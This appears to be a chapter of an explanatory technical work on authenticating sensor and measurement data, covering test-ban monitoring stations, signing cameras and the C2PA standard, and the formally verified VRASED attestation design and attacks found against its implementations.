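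*Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), a Sandia report, recommended public-key authentication at all critical monitoring stations. Draelos's *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996) also recommended signatures on commands sent to the stations, tamper protection for the sensor subsystems, and short-term archives. A forged command could change a station's settings while its data remained correctly signed. Draelos also identified the international data centre as a potential single point of failure. Signing data at the station reduces that risk because a state that obtains the raw data can check them without trusting the centre.

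In *Data surety demonstrations* (1998), Herrington summarized tests of signing equipment retrofitted to an existing station, signing equipment in a new system, and key management. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) extended the tests to a station that samples airborne particles. The team signed the station's messages with a cryptographic card, verified them at a data centre and replaced the station's key pair by remote command. In *Certification of U.S. International Monitoring System Stations* (2000), Herrington, Rembold and colleagues still called the correct implementation of authentication "problematic", partly because station operators and manufacturers had lacked detailed specifications.

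Today the private key is normally kept in a hardware token at the station. Miljanovic Tamarit, of the test-ban treaty organisation (CTBTO), describes an update to its station software that lets these tokens use elliptic-curve signatures. The software authenticates both data and commands and, according to a CTBTO poster, is used at more than 100 sites. In equipment from the seismometer manufacturer Güralp, a card signs a hash of each block of data. According to Güralp's *CD1.1 User Manual*, this lets the receiver confirm that the block came from a particular digitiser. As with the pressure gauge, the signature does not protect the data before it is signed.

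Sandia National Laboratories (2019) lists three principles for treaty monitoring devices in general. The device signs all data at the source, numbers its messages, and sits in an enclosure that destroys the private key when it detects tampering. If someone opens the enclosure, the verifier can tell because valid signatures stop. This works only if the enclosure detects the intruder, and researchers who study seals have defeated many of them.

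Some data should be verifiable by fewer parties than Simmons had in mind. For on-site inspections, a 2025 conference poster by Mukhortova describes signatures that only chosen parties, such as the CTBTO's servers and the inspected state, can verify. These parties can convert such a signature into an ordinary one if they later need to show it to others.

The stations also differ from Simmons's original case in who runs them. US operators run the American stations, and Russia runs its own. Having the host's own staff look after the equipment reduces the worry about a hidden channel to a foreign state, but it also gives those staff constant access to the equipment. The CTBTO therefore examines each station before accepting it. Herrington and colleagues describe the preparation of US stations for this examination. Engineers compare the sensor with a calibrated one placed beside it, check the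 digitiser's clock against satellite time, and test the physical security of the signing device. Some stations must also operate for at least three months before the examination. These checks give direct evidence about the sensor's accuracy and placement, but only for the period of the examination.

### Valid signatures on a quiet record

A state that wants to hide a test can reduce the seismic signal without attacking the cryptography. An explosion packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large underground cavity, the gas pressure spreads over a wide area of wall, and the waves are weaker. The seismometer accurately measures a small tremor, and the token correctly signs the measurement. All seven premises can hold, but the inference from "small tremor" to "no nuclear test" is still wrong because the world model doesn't include cavities.

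Coxhead and Jepsen point out that the system's practical limit is picking out suspicious events, not detecting them. Natural events as strong as a small nuclear test occur many times a day, and about 100 events a day may still need further investigation after automatic and human screening. A muffled explosion is therefore hard to notice even when several stations have recorded it.

The host can also disturb the ground near the sensor. Heavy machinery or a well-timed quarry blast could mask a weak signal, much as the loudspeakers in the accelerometer experiments acted on a chip's physical input. The record would have a valid signature and accurately show how the ground moved at that spot. A verifier might notice the unusual noise, but quarries and roads are legal, so one noisy hour would be weak evidence of deliberate interference.

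Switching the station off is cruder. The frame count reveals that records are missing but not what they would have contained.

### The Russian stations that stopped transmitting in 2019

On 8 August 2019, an explosion during a rocket engine test near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed at least five people and caused a brief rise in radiation. The monitoring system's radionuclide stations detect radioactive particles from any source, including accidents like this one that are not nuclear tests. According to *Radiation Monitoring Stations Offline After Mysterious Russian Blast* (VOA News, 2019), the two Russian stations closest to the site went offline two days after the explosion, and two more did on 13 August. *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019) puts the number of stations that went offline at five.

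Operators at the Dubna and Kirov stations told the CTBTO that they had communication and network problems, according to The Moscow Times' *4 Russian Nuclear Monitors 'Went Silent' Following Rocket Explosion* (2019). Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov later said that sending the data was voluntary and that the accident was not a matter for the CTBTO, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says It Won't Share Rocket Explosion Data as Suspicions Swirl* (2019). The legal argument has some weight because the treaty had not entered into force. But Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) notes that Russia had opted into the data-sharing system and that stations normally transmit automatically. The CTBTO's executive secretary, Lassina Zerbo, linked the outages to the explosion. Two of the stations were operating again by 20 August,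 according to RFE/RL's *Silence At Russian Nuclear-Monitoring Stations Fuel Fears Over Extent Of Deadly Blast* (2019).

*The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019), a guest post on Arms Control Wonk, is about the chance that several detectors fail at once by coincidence. Suppose, for illustration, that each station is offline 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that four particular stations are offline at once is 0.05⁴, or about six in a million, so four unrelated faults are a poor explanation. The calculation can't distinguish a shared network fault from an order to stop transmitting, since either would cut off data from several stations together.

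Signed records could help to decide whether a gap in the data came from a network fault. In their station tests, Herrington and colleagues checked that the equipment stores data during a communication failure and sends them afterwards. After a pure network fault, the missing records should arrive late, with valid signatures and an unbroken frame count, and the host could not have edited them in the meantime. Records that never arrive are harder to interpret, because the detectors may have been off, the storage may have failed, or someone may be withholding the records.

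### Overlapping stations

The main protection against a station that goes silent or sends false data is that other stations cover the same area. Coxhead and Jepsen say that several stations, usually in different countries, would detect most events of interest. Suppose six stations in four countries normally register a tremor of a certain size under the host country, and two of them belong to the host. If those two show no tremor at 03:12 while the other four record waves whose arrival times point to one origin, the two quiet records are suspect. To hide the event, the host would have to corrupt stations run by other governments.

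A vote among seismic stations is more reliable than a vote among three identical speed sensors in one car, because the stations are far apart and their operators answer to governments with different interests.

On 10 August 2019 the CTBTO reported that four international stations had detected an event coinciding with the explosion, according to The Moscow Times. This put the explosion on record regardless of what happened to the radionuclide stations. But Bushuev and Lasica report that in the model Zerbo published, the cloud of airborne particles would have travelled almost entirely over Russian territory. Stations abroad could therefore do little to replace the missing radiation measurements.

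Seismic monitoring has a similar limit for small explosions. Seismic waves weaken with distance, so the signal from a small test in a cavity may be clear only at the nearest stations, which are likely to be the host's. A certificate that relies on overlapping coverage should state the smallest explosion that stations outside the host's control could detect, because the verifier depends on the host's equipment to detect anything smaller.

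Even when the stations agree, the last premise, checking, depends on governments. The CTBTO collects and analyses data but leaves judgements on compliance to the member states, and an on-site inspection would need the approval of at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council. Coxhead and Jepsen expect that records from several countries would make an inspection request hard to dismiss as abusive, but states could still disagree about what the records mean.

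### Authenticating the equipment

Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, distinguishes authenticating data from authenticating equipment. Authenticating data means showing that they came from the specified equipment in the designated time window and that nobody altered them afterwards. Authenticating equipment means gaining confidence that its hardware and software accurately report the state of what they monitor. Simmons's solution for authenticating data assumed that the equipment had already been authenticated.

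The second is hardest where the equipment measures nuclear warheads, because the host has secrets to protect and wants to handle the instruments itself. Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues, in *Defining the Questions* (2010), assume that the host supplies the measurement system and that no part that has recorded classified information may leave the country. The monitor therefore cannot take apart the instrument that made the measurement and has to examine a supposedly identical one.

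In random selection, the host presents several copies, and the monitor chooses one to use and another to take home and inspect. If the host has altered five of ten copies, the chance that the monitor installs an altered copy and takes home a sound one is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%. If the monitor takes two copies home, the host does best by altering three, and its chance of success falls to 17.5%. Even if the monitor took apart all nine other copies, a host that altered only one would still succeed one time in ten.

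These figures assume that the copies stay where the monitor put them. Hauck and colleagues draw on research into stage magic to argue that this isn't safe to assume. People often fail to notice a swap when their attention is elsewhere, and a fire alarm or medical emergency would provide the distraction. They recommend immediately placing a chosen component in a tamper-indicating container. They also say that the monitor's overall confidence depends on the product of its confidence in each measure, so five measures at 95% each would give about 77%.

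The host's own safety checks give it another chance to tamper with the instrument. The host needs to confirm that the instrument is safe near weapons and does not record secrets, and *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) notes that this may involve intrusive access without the inspector present. The published version, *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), proposes a test that covers many components at once. Fuzz testing feeds a system a large number of varied inputs, and differential fuzz testing compares the system's responses with those of a trusted reference. For a seismometer, this could mean shaking it in patterns that the host cannot predict and comparing the output with that of a trusted unit. Unlike the random challenges to a radar sensor, the method does not require the sensor to emit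 anything, but it relies on a reference that the host has never altered. It could also miss a modification that becomes active only under conditions the test does not reproduce.

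## Cameras that sign photographs

An inspector's photograph of a pressure dial is a measurement record, but a camera is easier for its owner to tamper with than a borehole seismometer is for a host state, because the owner can take the camera home. News agencies, insurers and courts also want to rely on photographs from people they have no particular reason to trust, so several camera makers have put signing keys into their cameras. The newer cameras follow a standard published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group in which Adobe, Google and Microsoft take part.

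### From the shutter to the validator

C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, describes how a camera signs a picture, say of a dial showing 8.2 bar. The camera computes a hash of the image and writes several assertions, which are statements about the picture such as the camera model and the time. It lists the hash and the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with its private key. The hash ties the signed claim to this one picture. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, commonly called a Content Credential, which the camera embeds in the JPEG file.

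The signature shows only that someone used a particular private key. To link the key to a camera, a certificate authority signs a certificate for the matching public key, and C2PA maintains a list of approved authorities. A validator, which is a program or website that checks manifests, recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and follows the chain of certificates from the camera up to an authority on the list. If someone has moved the needle from 11 to 8.2 with editing software, the hash no longer matches.

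C2PA grades the result in three steps. A manifest is well-formed if software can read it, valid if the signature matches and the certificate has not expired or been revoked, and trusted if the certificate chain ends at an approved authority. None of these grades concerns the scene in front of the lens, and C2PA says that provenance information alone "cannot tell you whether the digital content is true, accurate or factual".

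The credentials also give only limited evidence that a picture is recent. Canon, which planned to roll out a C2PA system for news organisations from May 2026, warns that the capture time comes from the camera's internal clock and may be wrong. An outside time-stamping authority can confirm that a signed file existed by a certain moment, but the picture may be much older. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that nothing in the signed data refers to this time-stamp, so anyone can remove it and attach another. An honest authority stamps only the present time, so replacing the time-stamp makes a picture look newer than it is. The validators displayed the new date without a warning.

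C2PA does even less to show that a set of photographs is complete. It does not stop someone from removing the whole manifest, and one picture's credential does not show how many other pictures the photographer took. A plant operator could photograph the dial all day and submit only the frame in which the needle was below 10.

### The keys that ElcomSoft recovered

Canon and Nikon sold cameras that signed photographs well before C2PA existed. ElcomSoft, a Russian maker of forensic software, announced in *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (2010) that it had extracted signing keys from Canon cameras and used them to sign altered pictures, which Canon's verification kit accepted. The keys were for a message authentication code, so anyone who held one could both verify signatures and forge them. GCVE, a vulnerability database, lists ten affected models and describes the problem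 as a design flaw that cannot be fixed.

Nikon's system used public-key signatures, which should have been an improvement. The camera hashed the image and its metadata separately and signed each hash with a 1,024-bit RSA key. But Katalov (2011), in *Nikon Image Authentication System*, reported that ElcomSoft, a small company, had extracted the private key from a camera, and that this undermined the signatures of all nine current models with the feature. The attack required a camera and skill in reverse engineering. ElcomSoft stood to gain from the publicity, but it posted the forged pictures, so anyone with Nikon's software could test the claim.

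According to Katalov, a repair would require Nikon to redesign how the camera stores its key, generate a new key, and revoke the old one through an update to its validation software. Revoking the old key would also invalidate every genuine picture signed with it. He reported no meaningful response from Nikon. Schneier (2011), in *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked*, recalled co-authoring a paper fifteen years earlier on using a hash chain to cope with a stolen key. If each picture's record contains the hash of the previous record, someone who later steals the key cannot insert a forgery into a sequence whose latest hash someone else already holds.

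### A camera that signed someone else's picture

Nikon launched its C2PA service on 27 August 2025 with firmware 2.00 for the Z6III, a mirrorless camera (Nikon, 2025). Photographers could apply for a certificate and load it onto the camera through Nikon's cloud service. Nikon said this would let them prove that a photo came from a Nikon camera.

Within about a week, Adam Horshack, a photographer with two Z6IIIs, got one of them to sign a picture it had not taken. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, the fault was in the Multiple Exposure mode, which can blend a new shot with a picture already on the memory card. The camera did not check whether the stored picture was signed, and it signed the blend as if it had taken the whole image. Horshack's first demonstration used a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack!", which he had photographed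 with his other Z6III, which had no certificate.

That image was still a photograph, but a few weeks later Horshack had the camera sign an AI-generated image of a pug piloting an airliner. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* describes the result as an exact digital copy of the generated image, made without photographing a screen. Horshack used a camera with a certificate, a second camera body and software he wrote himself. He did not need the signing key or break any cryptography.

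Remote attestation would not have detected this, because the camera was running the firmware that Nikon had released. The intended-signer premise still failed, because the approved program let its user get a signature for any picture he liked, as malware on the pressure gauge would have done for an attacker. A certificate that relies on this premise should specify which inputs the approved program will sign, as well as which program holds the key.

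PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported that Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and announced the suspension of the service the next day, nine days after the launch. Later that month, Nikon emailed users that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* adds that the credentials on existing pictures, including genuine ones, could no longer serve as proof of provenance.

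Nikon promised to announce when the service would resume but gave no timetable, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. It does not appear to have made that announcement by late 2026. *Nikon Z6 lll gets shooting boost*, in What Digital Camera, lists fixes to exposure, autofocus and continuous shooting in firmware 2.01, which was available by October 2026, but doesn't mention signing. Nikon could have fixed the fault without mentioning it, but photographers would still need new certificates.

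### Why validators went on accepting the pug

Suspending the service stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates. PetaPixel reported that cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing photographs as long as their owners did not connect them to Nikon's cloud service, which would remove it.

Revocation was supposed to make Horshack's pictures fail validation. The standard C2PA software can check whether an authority has revoked a certificate, but the validation tools available at the time skipped this check by default. The pictures failed when the check was switched on. Nikon could not change the default because other organisations maintain the tools.

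The problem continued into 2026. Golaszewski and colleagues ran an AI image signed by a Z6III through two validators that C2PA had certified as conforming. Adobe's validator reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid, but neither reported the revocation. Golaszewski and colleagues say they ran the test more than six months after the revocation, which they date to November 2025. Their paper dates from April 2026, less than six months later, so the interval fits Nikon's September announcement better.

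C2PA made checking for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy. Its specification allows only one method, in which the validator asks an online service about a single certificate. Whoever runs that service may learn who is examining which camera's pictures. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that the older method, which the specification forbids, is more private because the validator downloads the full list of revoked certificates and searches it locally, so nobody learns which certificate it is checking. They recommend making revocation checks mandatory, which seems right, since C2PA's own definition of a valid manifest requires an unrevoked certificate.

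Even a mandatory revocation check depends on the right date. Under C2PA, a signature is meant to remain valid after the certificate is revoked if a time-stamp shows that the camera signed while the certificate was still good. This works when a key is stolen on a known day, because older pictures keep their credentials. The Z6III had its fault from the first day, so Nikon had to void all the credentials. C2PA also lets a signer fetch the certificate's revocation status when it signs and attach that status to the picture. For the pug picture, the attached status could have shown that the certificate was in good standing.

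### Three failures and their repairs

The Canon, Nikon and Z6III cases involve two different premises. A third fails when a camera works perfectly but points at the wrong thing.

| What fails | Premise | Example | Does a firmware update help? | Does revocation help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key leaks | Key secrecy | Canon in 2010, Nikon in 2011 | Only if the camera can store a new key safely | Yes, where validators check |
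| The right camera signs the wrong input | Intended signer | Nikon Z6III in 2025 | Yes, for future pictures | Yes, for pictures already signed |
| The camera photographs a screen or a staged scene | Placement | A monitor showing a dial at 8.2 bar | No | No |

Revoking a leaked key affects pictures from every camera that shares it. That means one owner's pictures if each camera has its own key, or every owner's if a whole product range shares one. Better storage makes a leak less likely but does not rule it out, since researchers have extracted keys even from processors designed to protect them.

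The Z6III's fault has simple remedies. PetaPixel suggested that the camera should refuse unsigned pictures in Multiple Exposure mode, and Horshack suggested that it should not sign multiple exposures at all. An owner who wants to cheat will not install either firmware update, so Nikon would also have to withhold certificates from cameras with old firmware.

C2PA's threat model includes a related gap that no firmware can close. An attacker who opens the camera and adds some electronics might feed in false data between the lens and the processor, and the processor would sign it. One answer is to sign the data in the image sensor itself. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) describes such a design, Apple Reference Images. The sensor generates its own key pair in the factory and, according to Apple, never releases the private key. When the photographer takes a picture, the sensor signs the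 raw pixel data together with a digest that covers the time and details of the device. A second chip in the phone signs a hash of that signature together with further camera data.

A foreign picture on a memory card would have no sensor signature, so Horshack's method should fail against this design. However, the design changes the trusted base more than it shrinks it. Apple's servers convert the raw pixel data into a viewable picture. They also check both signatures and the revocation status, calculate a confidence score for the sensor, and sign the finished JPEG. A verifier has to trust that Apple's factory paired the right keys with the right phones and that Apple's servers converted the data faithfully.

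### Photographs of screens

A sensor that signs its own output would still sign a photograph of a monitor. *How Relevant is the Turing Test in the Age of Sophisbots?* (2019) called this the "analog hole" and described someone playing a fake video on a screen and recording it with an approved camera. C2PA's threat model gives the example of photographing a picture on a high-definition television. It classes this as an attack on human assumptions, since the camera correctly signs what came through the lens. The attack needs a camera and a good screen, so it is far easier than recovering the signing key.

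Software can look for traces of the screen, such as the moiré pattern that appears when two fine grids overlap. But *Solutions to Deepfakes* (2024) considers detection difficult from a single picture taken through one lens, because the lens flattens real three-dimensional scenes into two dimensions too. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) is more hopeful about trained detectors, because recognising screens, prints and loudspeakers is a narrower task than recognising everything an AI system might generate. It also proposes including depth in the signed data, measured with two lenses, infrared pulses or lidar, which uses laser light.

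Depth would help most at close range. A point at distance z shifts by fB/z pixels between the images from two lenses a distance B apart, where f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose B is 1 cm and f is 3,000. In a real cockpit, a pug 1 m away would shift by 30 pixels and an instrument panel 2 m away by 15. If a monitor 1 m away displayed the same scene, both would shift by 30. At 30 m the shift is one pixel, and at 300 m it is a tenth of a pixel, so a large projection far from the camera could be hard to tell from a range of hills.

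Depth data is often less useful for photographs of measurements. A pressure dial is nearly flat, so a genuine close-up would give depth readings similar to those from a photograph of a screen. A wider shot that includes the pipes behind the dial would be better evidence. Depth data can't detect a staged scene. Someone who unscrews the dial from the vessel and sets its needle to 8.2 has a real three-dimensional object to photograph, and every sensor in the camera would record it correctly.

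The depth data needs the same protection as the picture. *Detecting Generated-Depth Injection Attacks on RGB-D Place Authentication* (2026) studies systems that recognise a location from a colour image with depth. Its attacker has public pictures of the place and an AI model that estimates depth from a single image, but has never been there and owns no depth sensor. The attacker inserts the estimated depth after the real sensor has taken its reading, so a tamper-resistant sensor does not help if the software that handles its readings is unprotected. A camera that uses depth to detect when it is photographing a screen would have to sign the depth and the picture together, at the sensors. Otherwise its owner could supply a false depth map, much as Horshack supplied a false picture.

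## VRASED, an attestation design with machine-checked proofs

The Nikon Z6III signed an AI-generated picture because nobody had closed the route from its memory card to its signing key. Engineers can try to prove that a much simpler device has no such route. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018) did this for an attestation design called VRASED in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*, and presented the design at the USENIX Security conference in 2019. They believed VRASED was the first remote attestation scheme with formal verification of both its design and its implementation.

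VRASED is for very small processors such as Texas Instruments' MSP430, a 16-bit processor that can address about 64 kilobytes of memory. The MSP430 is common in cars and utility meters and could also run the pressure gauge. A dedicated security chip would cost too much for such devices, so VRASED runs mostly in software and adds a small circuit to protect that software.

### The attestation software and the hardware monitor

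In VRASED's threat model, the attacker controls all the ordinary software on the device, can read and change any memory that the hardware does not protect, and can move malware around to hide it. The attacker may also control direct memory access (DMA), which lets other circuits read and write memory without going through the processor.

The attestation software and a secret key K are in read-only memory. When the verifier sends a challenge, the software combines it with K to derive a one-time key. It then uses this key to compute a tag over the memory being checked, using HMAC, a message authentication code built from a hash function. The verifier also holds K, so it can compute the tag that the approved firmware should produce and compare the two. Because the verifier could have produced the tag itself, the tag would not convince an outsider, as with the shared-key seismic stations. Checking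 4 kilobytes takes about 0.45 seconds at 8 MHz.

The hardware monitor watches seven signals inside the processor. They show which instruction is running, whether an interrupt has occurred, and which memory addresses the processor or a DMA circuit is using. The monitor has a single output, which restarts the processor before the next instruction if any rule is broken. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues say malware gains nothing from these restarts, since it could already restart an unmodified chip. The monitor takes about 434 lines of hardware code and increases the number of logic cells by 6.3%.

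### What the two parts have to guarantee

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues divided secure attestation into seven properties. Three protect the key, K: only the attestation software may read K, nothing derived from K except the finished tag may remain where other programs can find it, and a restart must not expose any leftover data.

The other four concern execution. The software must compute the right tag, its code must be impossible to change, nothing may interrupt it, and it must always run from its first instruction to its last. Without the last rule, malware could jump into the middle of the attestation code, which has access to K, and use fragments of it to produce a valid tag for the wrong memory. If something could interrupt the software, malware could move to memory that the software had already examined.

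Read-only memory prevents changes to the code, and a verified cryptographic library computes the tag. The monitor has to enforce the other five properties.

### One temporal formula in words

The rules for the monitor are written in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment", X "at the next step", F "at some later moment" and U "until". The rule that protects K is

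G { ¬(PC ∈ CR) ∧ R_en ∧ (D_addr ∈ KR) → reset }

PC is the address of the current instruction, CR is the region that holds the attestation software, and KR is the region that holds K. R_en is on when the processor reads from memory, and D_addr is the address it reads. The formula means that the reset signal is on whenever an instruction from outside the attestation software reads from KR. If malware tries to copy the first byte of K, all three conditions on the left are true and the processor restarts.

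There are ten such formulas. One requires a restart if an interrupt arrives while the attestation software is running, and another does the same for DMA. A third allows the processor to leave the attestation software only from its last instruction.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues designed the monitor as several finite-state machines, circuits that are always in one of a fixed number of states. The machine that guards K has only two states, "run" and "reset". The researchers checked the machines with NuSMV, a model checker, which searches every state a machine can reach for one that breaks a formula. They then joined the machines into one circuit, which restarts the processor if any machine triggers a reset, and used a tool to translate this circuit automatically into NuSMV's language to avoid copying errors.

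Checking all ten formulas on the combined circuit took 0.28 seconds and 13.6 megabytes of memory on a desktop computer. The check was fast because NuSMV examined only the monitor. The proof represented the rest of the processor by assumptions about the seven signals.

### The verified HMAC code

The HMAC code comes from HACL*, a cryptographic library written in F*, a language that lets programmers prove their code is correct. The proofs show that the code computes the standard function for every input and never reads or writes outside its own memory. They also show that no branch depends on a secret, which makes it harder to learn the key by timing the calculation. A tool translates the F* code into C.

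HACL* does not erase its working memory, so traces of K could remain there after the calculation. VRASED therefore reserves 2,332 bytes, about 3% of the address space, that only the attestation software can use. An alternative that uses less memory is to compute a second HMAC with a dummy key. The code always uses the same memory locations for inputs of the same length, so the second calculation overwrites the traces of the first. Running it doubles the total time to 0.9 seconds, and the chip must also erase its memory at every start in case a restart interrupts the calculation.

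The guarantee for the HMAC code is written in F* and the rest of the proof in temporal logic, so De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues translated the guarantee by hand. NuSMV could not have detected a mistake in that translation.

### Soundness and security

The individual properties are useful only if together they give the verifier a reliable report. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues defined two overall goals and used a theorem prover to connect the properties to those goals.

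Soundness means that the tag matches the memory as it was when attestation began. If the attestation software starts while the memory contains M and reaches its last instruction without a restart, the stored result must be HMAC(KDF(K, c), M), where c is the challenge and KDF is the function that derives the one-time key. This matters because malware could move around in memory during the 0.45 seconds of attestation, which is a long time for a processor that runs millions of instructions per second.

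VRASED is defined as secure if every attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of winning the following game. The attacker controls all the ordinary software and can run the attestation software many times before receiving a random challenge. The attacker wins by returning some memory content M with a tag that is correct for M, even though the memory did not contain M when the attestation software ran.

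The proof first shows that the attacker cannot learn K, except with negligible probability. It then shows that anyone who could win the game without K could also forge HMAC tags. Cryptographers believe such forgery is infeasible but have not proved it, so the strength of HMAC belongs in the trusted base.

### Seven axioms and one exclusion

The proof rests on seven axioms. The first five describe the processor and the last two describe the compiler, the program that turns C code into machine instructions.

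| Axiom | Part of the system | What it assumes | What could happen if it were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Processor | The program counter always holds the address of the instruction being executed | Malware could pass for the attestation software and read K |
| A2 | Processor | Every read or write shows up on the address and read/write signals | The monitor could miss a program reading K |
| A3 | Processor | Every DMA access shows up on the DMA signals | Another circuit could copy K unnoticed |
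| A4 | Processor | A restart sets all registers to zero, and software cannot change the restart routine | Parts of K could survive a restart |
| A5 | Processor | Every interrupt switches on the interrupt signal | Malware could break into the attestation software unnoticed |
| A6 | Compiler | A function leaves nothing behind in the registers it used | Parts of K could remain after attestation |
| A7 | Compiler | The machine code computes the same HMAC as the verified C code | The device could return a wrong tag |

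De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues state that OpenMSP430, the open-source version of the processor they used, satisfies A1 to A5. They took A6 and A7 from the compiler's specification, because no verified compiler existed for such small processors. The read-only memory holds only about 4.5 kilobytes, so the compiled code is short enough for an engineer to check both by inspection.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues also write that "Physical hardware attacks are out of scope in this paper." They assume the attacker cannot change the read-only memory, cause hardware faults or extract secrets through measurements that require physical presence, and they leave such attacks to standard tamper-resistance techniques. A certificate for the pressure vessel could therefore use the VRASED proof against malware that arrives over the network, but not against a contractor who takes the gauge home and tampers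 with its hardware.

### Sancus_V and the "Mind the Gap" study

In *Mind the Gap*, Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens (2022) tested how well such proofs protect actual implementations. They studied VRASED and Sancus_V, another verified MSP430 design, which Van Bulck and Piessens had helped develop.

Sancus_V is based on Sancus, which adds hardware that keeps a program and its data in a protected region of memory called an enclave. Software outside the enclave cannot read it, but may be able to interrupt the program inside. The processor finishes its current instruction before it responds to an interrupt, so the length of the delay reveals something about what the program is doing. This is a side channel, a leak through something other than a program's intended output. Sancus_V adds waiting time to hide the differences in delay.

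Sancus_V's designers proved that if an attacker without interrupts cannot tell two enclaves apart, an attacker with interrupts cannot either. According to *Beyond the Surface* (Van Bulck, 2024), describing the two versions of the processor, with and without interrupts, takes about 35 pages. The designers did the proof with pen and paper, whereas computers checked VRASED's proofs.

Bognar and colleagues found many attacks on the two implementations, and each one falsified a property the designers had proved. The attacks ranged from exploits of simple programming errors to a new DMA-based side channel. All ran in a cycle-accurate simulation of the circuits, so none depended on opening or damaging a chip. Van Bulck's slides report more than 16 mismatches and omissions in the two designs, citing both the 2022 study and a 2024 follow-up.

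Bognar and colleagues distinguish three causes:

- **The implementation differs from the model.** The Sancus_V model treats a forced restart as an event that every attacker can observe. The actual processor simply restarts, and an attacker who can use interrupts learns more about the timing than one who cannot. The 2024 follow-up found this example.
- **The model leaves out something an attacker can do.** The DMA side channel seems to belong here, since a proof cannot exclude a leak through a channel that its model does not contain.
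- **The reasoning contains an error.** A later paper on Sancus_V, *Exceptions Prove the Rule*, by Busi, Degano and colleagues, appears to provide an example. It concerns exceptions, the processor's response to events such as forbidden memory accesses. The slides for *Exceptions Prove the Rule* propose changing the model as well as the implementation to make the theorem true again, which suggests that the original proof had overlooked a case.

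These results bear on the probability that a premise of a safety certificate fails. VRASED's tags are 256 bits long, so a random guess succeeds about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts. But both designs that Bognar and colleagues examined had faults that made proved properties false. They chose the two designs themselves, so this is not an estimate of the failure rate among verified systems. Still, anyone writing a certificate would need a specific reason to put the chance of such a fault at one in a thousand.

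### Designs that took over VRASED's arguments

Bognar and colleagues list three open-source designs that base their security arguments on VRASED's. RATA helps a verifier detect whether a device's memory changed between two attestations, PURE lets a device prove that it has updated, restarted or erased its software, and APEX lets it prove that it has run a program.

Bognar and colleagues demonstrated one attack on APEX, against an extension that protects peripheral devices. They tested their other attacks only on VRASED itself, but warned that the three later designs might be vulnerable too. Reusing a proof saves a lot of work, but a fault in the original can affect every design that relies on it. Counting VRASED and APEX as two independent safeguards would therefore be a mistake, as it was with the two gauges on one cable.

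### Proof that a program ran

Even if every VRASED axiom holds, a valid attestation report does not show that the pressure reading came from the approved program. The report covers what the examined memory region contained when attestation began. Malware elsewhere on the gauge could send the control room a false reading of "8.20 bar" while the approved firmware in that region was unchanged, and the attestation report would still be correct.

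De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019), in *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*, describe several parts of this gap. Attestation does not show that the approved program ever ran, or that it finished. Malware could also have modified the program while it was running and restored it before the check. Nor does attestation link a particular output to the program. Their solution, first named VAPE and published in 2020 as APEX, adds what they call a proof of execution.

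The verifier sends the device a program and a fresh challenge. The device runs the program from beginning to end, then uses VRASED to produce a proof covering the program and its output, which the verifier checks. The proof is valid only if the program finished and nothing tampered with it or its output.

APEX runs the program first and attests afterwards, so the proof can cover the whole run. SMART, an earlier design, attested the program first and then started it. This could show that the program had begun to run, but malware might have interrupted it and never let it continue, or used DMA to change its output. APEX also avoids recording every branch the program takes, which would require more expensive hardware and a verifier that knows all the valid routes through the program. It adds around 2% to the registers and 12% to the look-up tables, the basic logic units of the test chip.

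On the gauge, a proof of execution would show the control room that the approved program had computed 8.20 from the converter's output, even if malware controlled everything else on the chip. It would cover the steps between the converter and the signature, which the plain signed reading left unprotected. It would also protect against the modified calibration constant, if the constant is part of the program the verifier sent.

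De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues write that the method can produce sensors that "cannot lie", even if an attacker controls all their software. This is true only in a narrow sense, because the proof of execution, like the gauge's signature, does not cover the diaphragm, the strain gauge or the amplifier. The proof also relies on VRASED's axioms and, like VRASED, excludes physical attacks.

### Patches and automated checks

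Bognar and colleagues published simple patches, where possible, for the faults they found. They also set up automatic builds that rerun the attacks so that other researchers can reproduce them. But they describe the patches as ad hoc repairs that do not address the underlying causes and cannot guarantee that no faults remain.

In *Bridging the Gap*, the follow-up that found the restart problem, Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2024) went further by automating part of the search. Their tool, ALVIE, sends sequences of actions to the Sancus implementation and records what an attacker could observe, including how long each action takes. It then builds a finite-state machine that reproduces the responses, without starting from the designers' model or reading the hardware code.

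To test the theorem about interrupts, ALVIE builds four of these machines. They represent two versions of an enclave that differ only in a secret value, each facing an attacker with interrupts and an attacker without them. If only the attacker with interrupts can tell the two versions apart, the theorem is false for the implementation. ALVIE then returns the sequence of actions that reveals the difference, and can turn it into a test program for later versions of Sancus.

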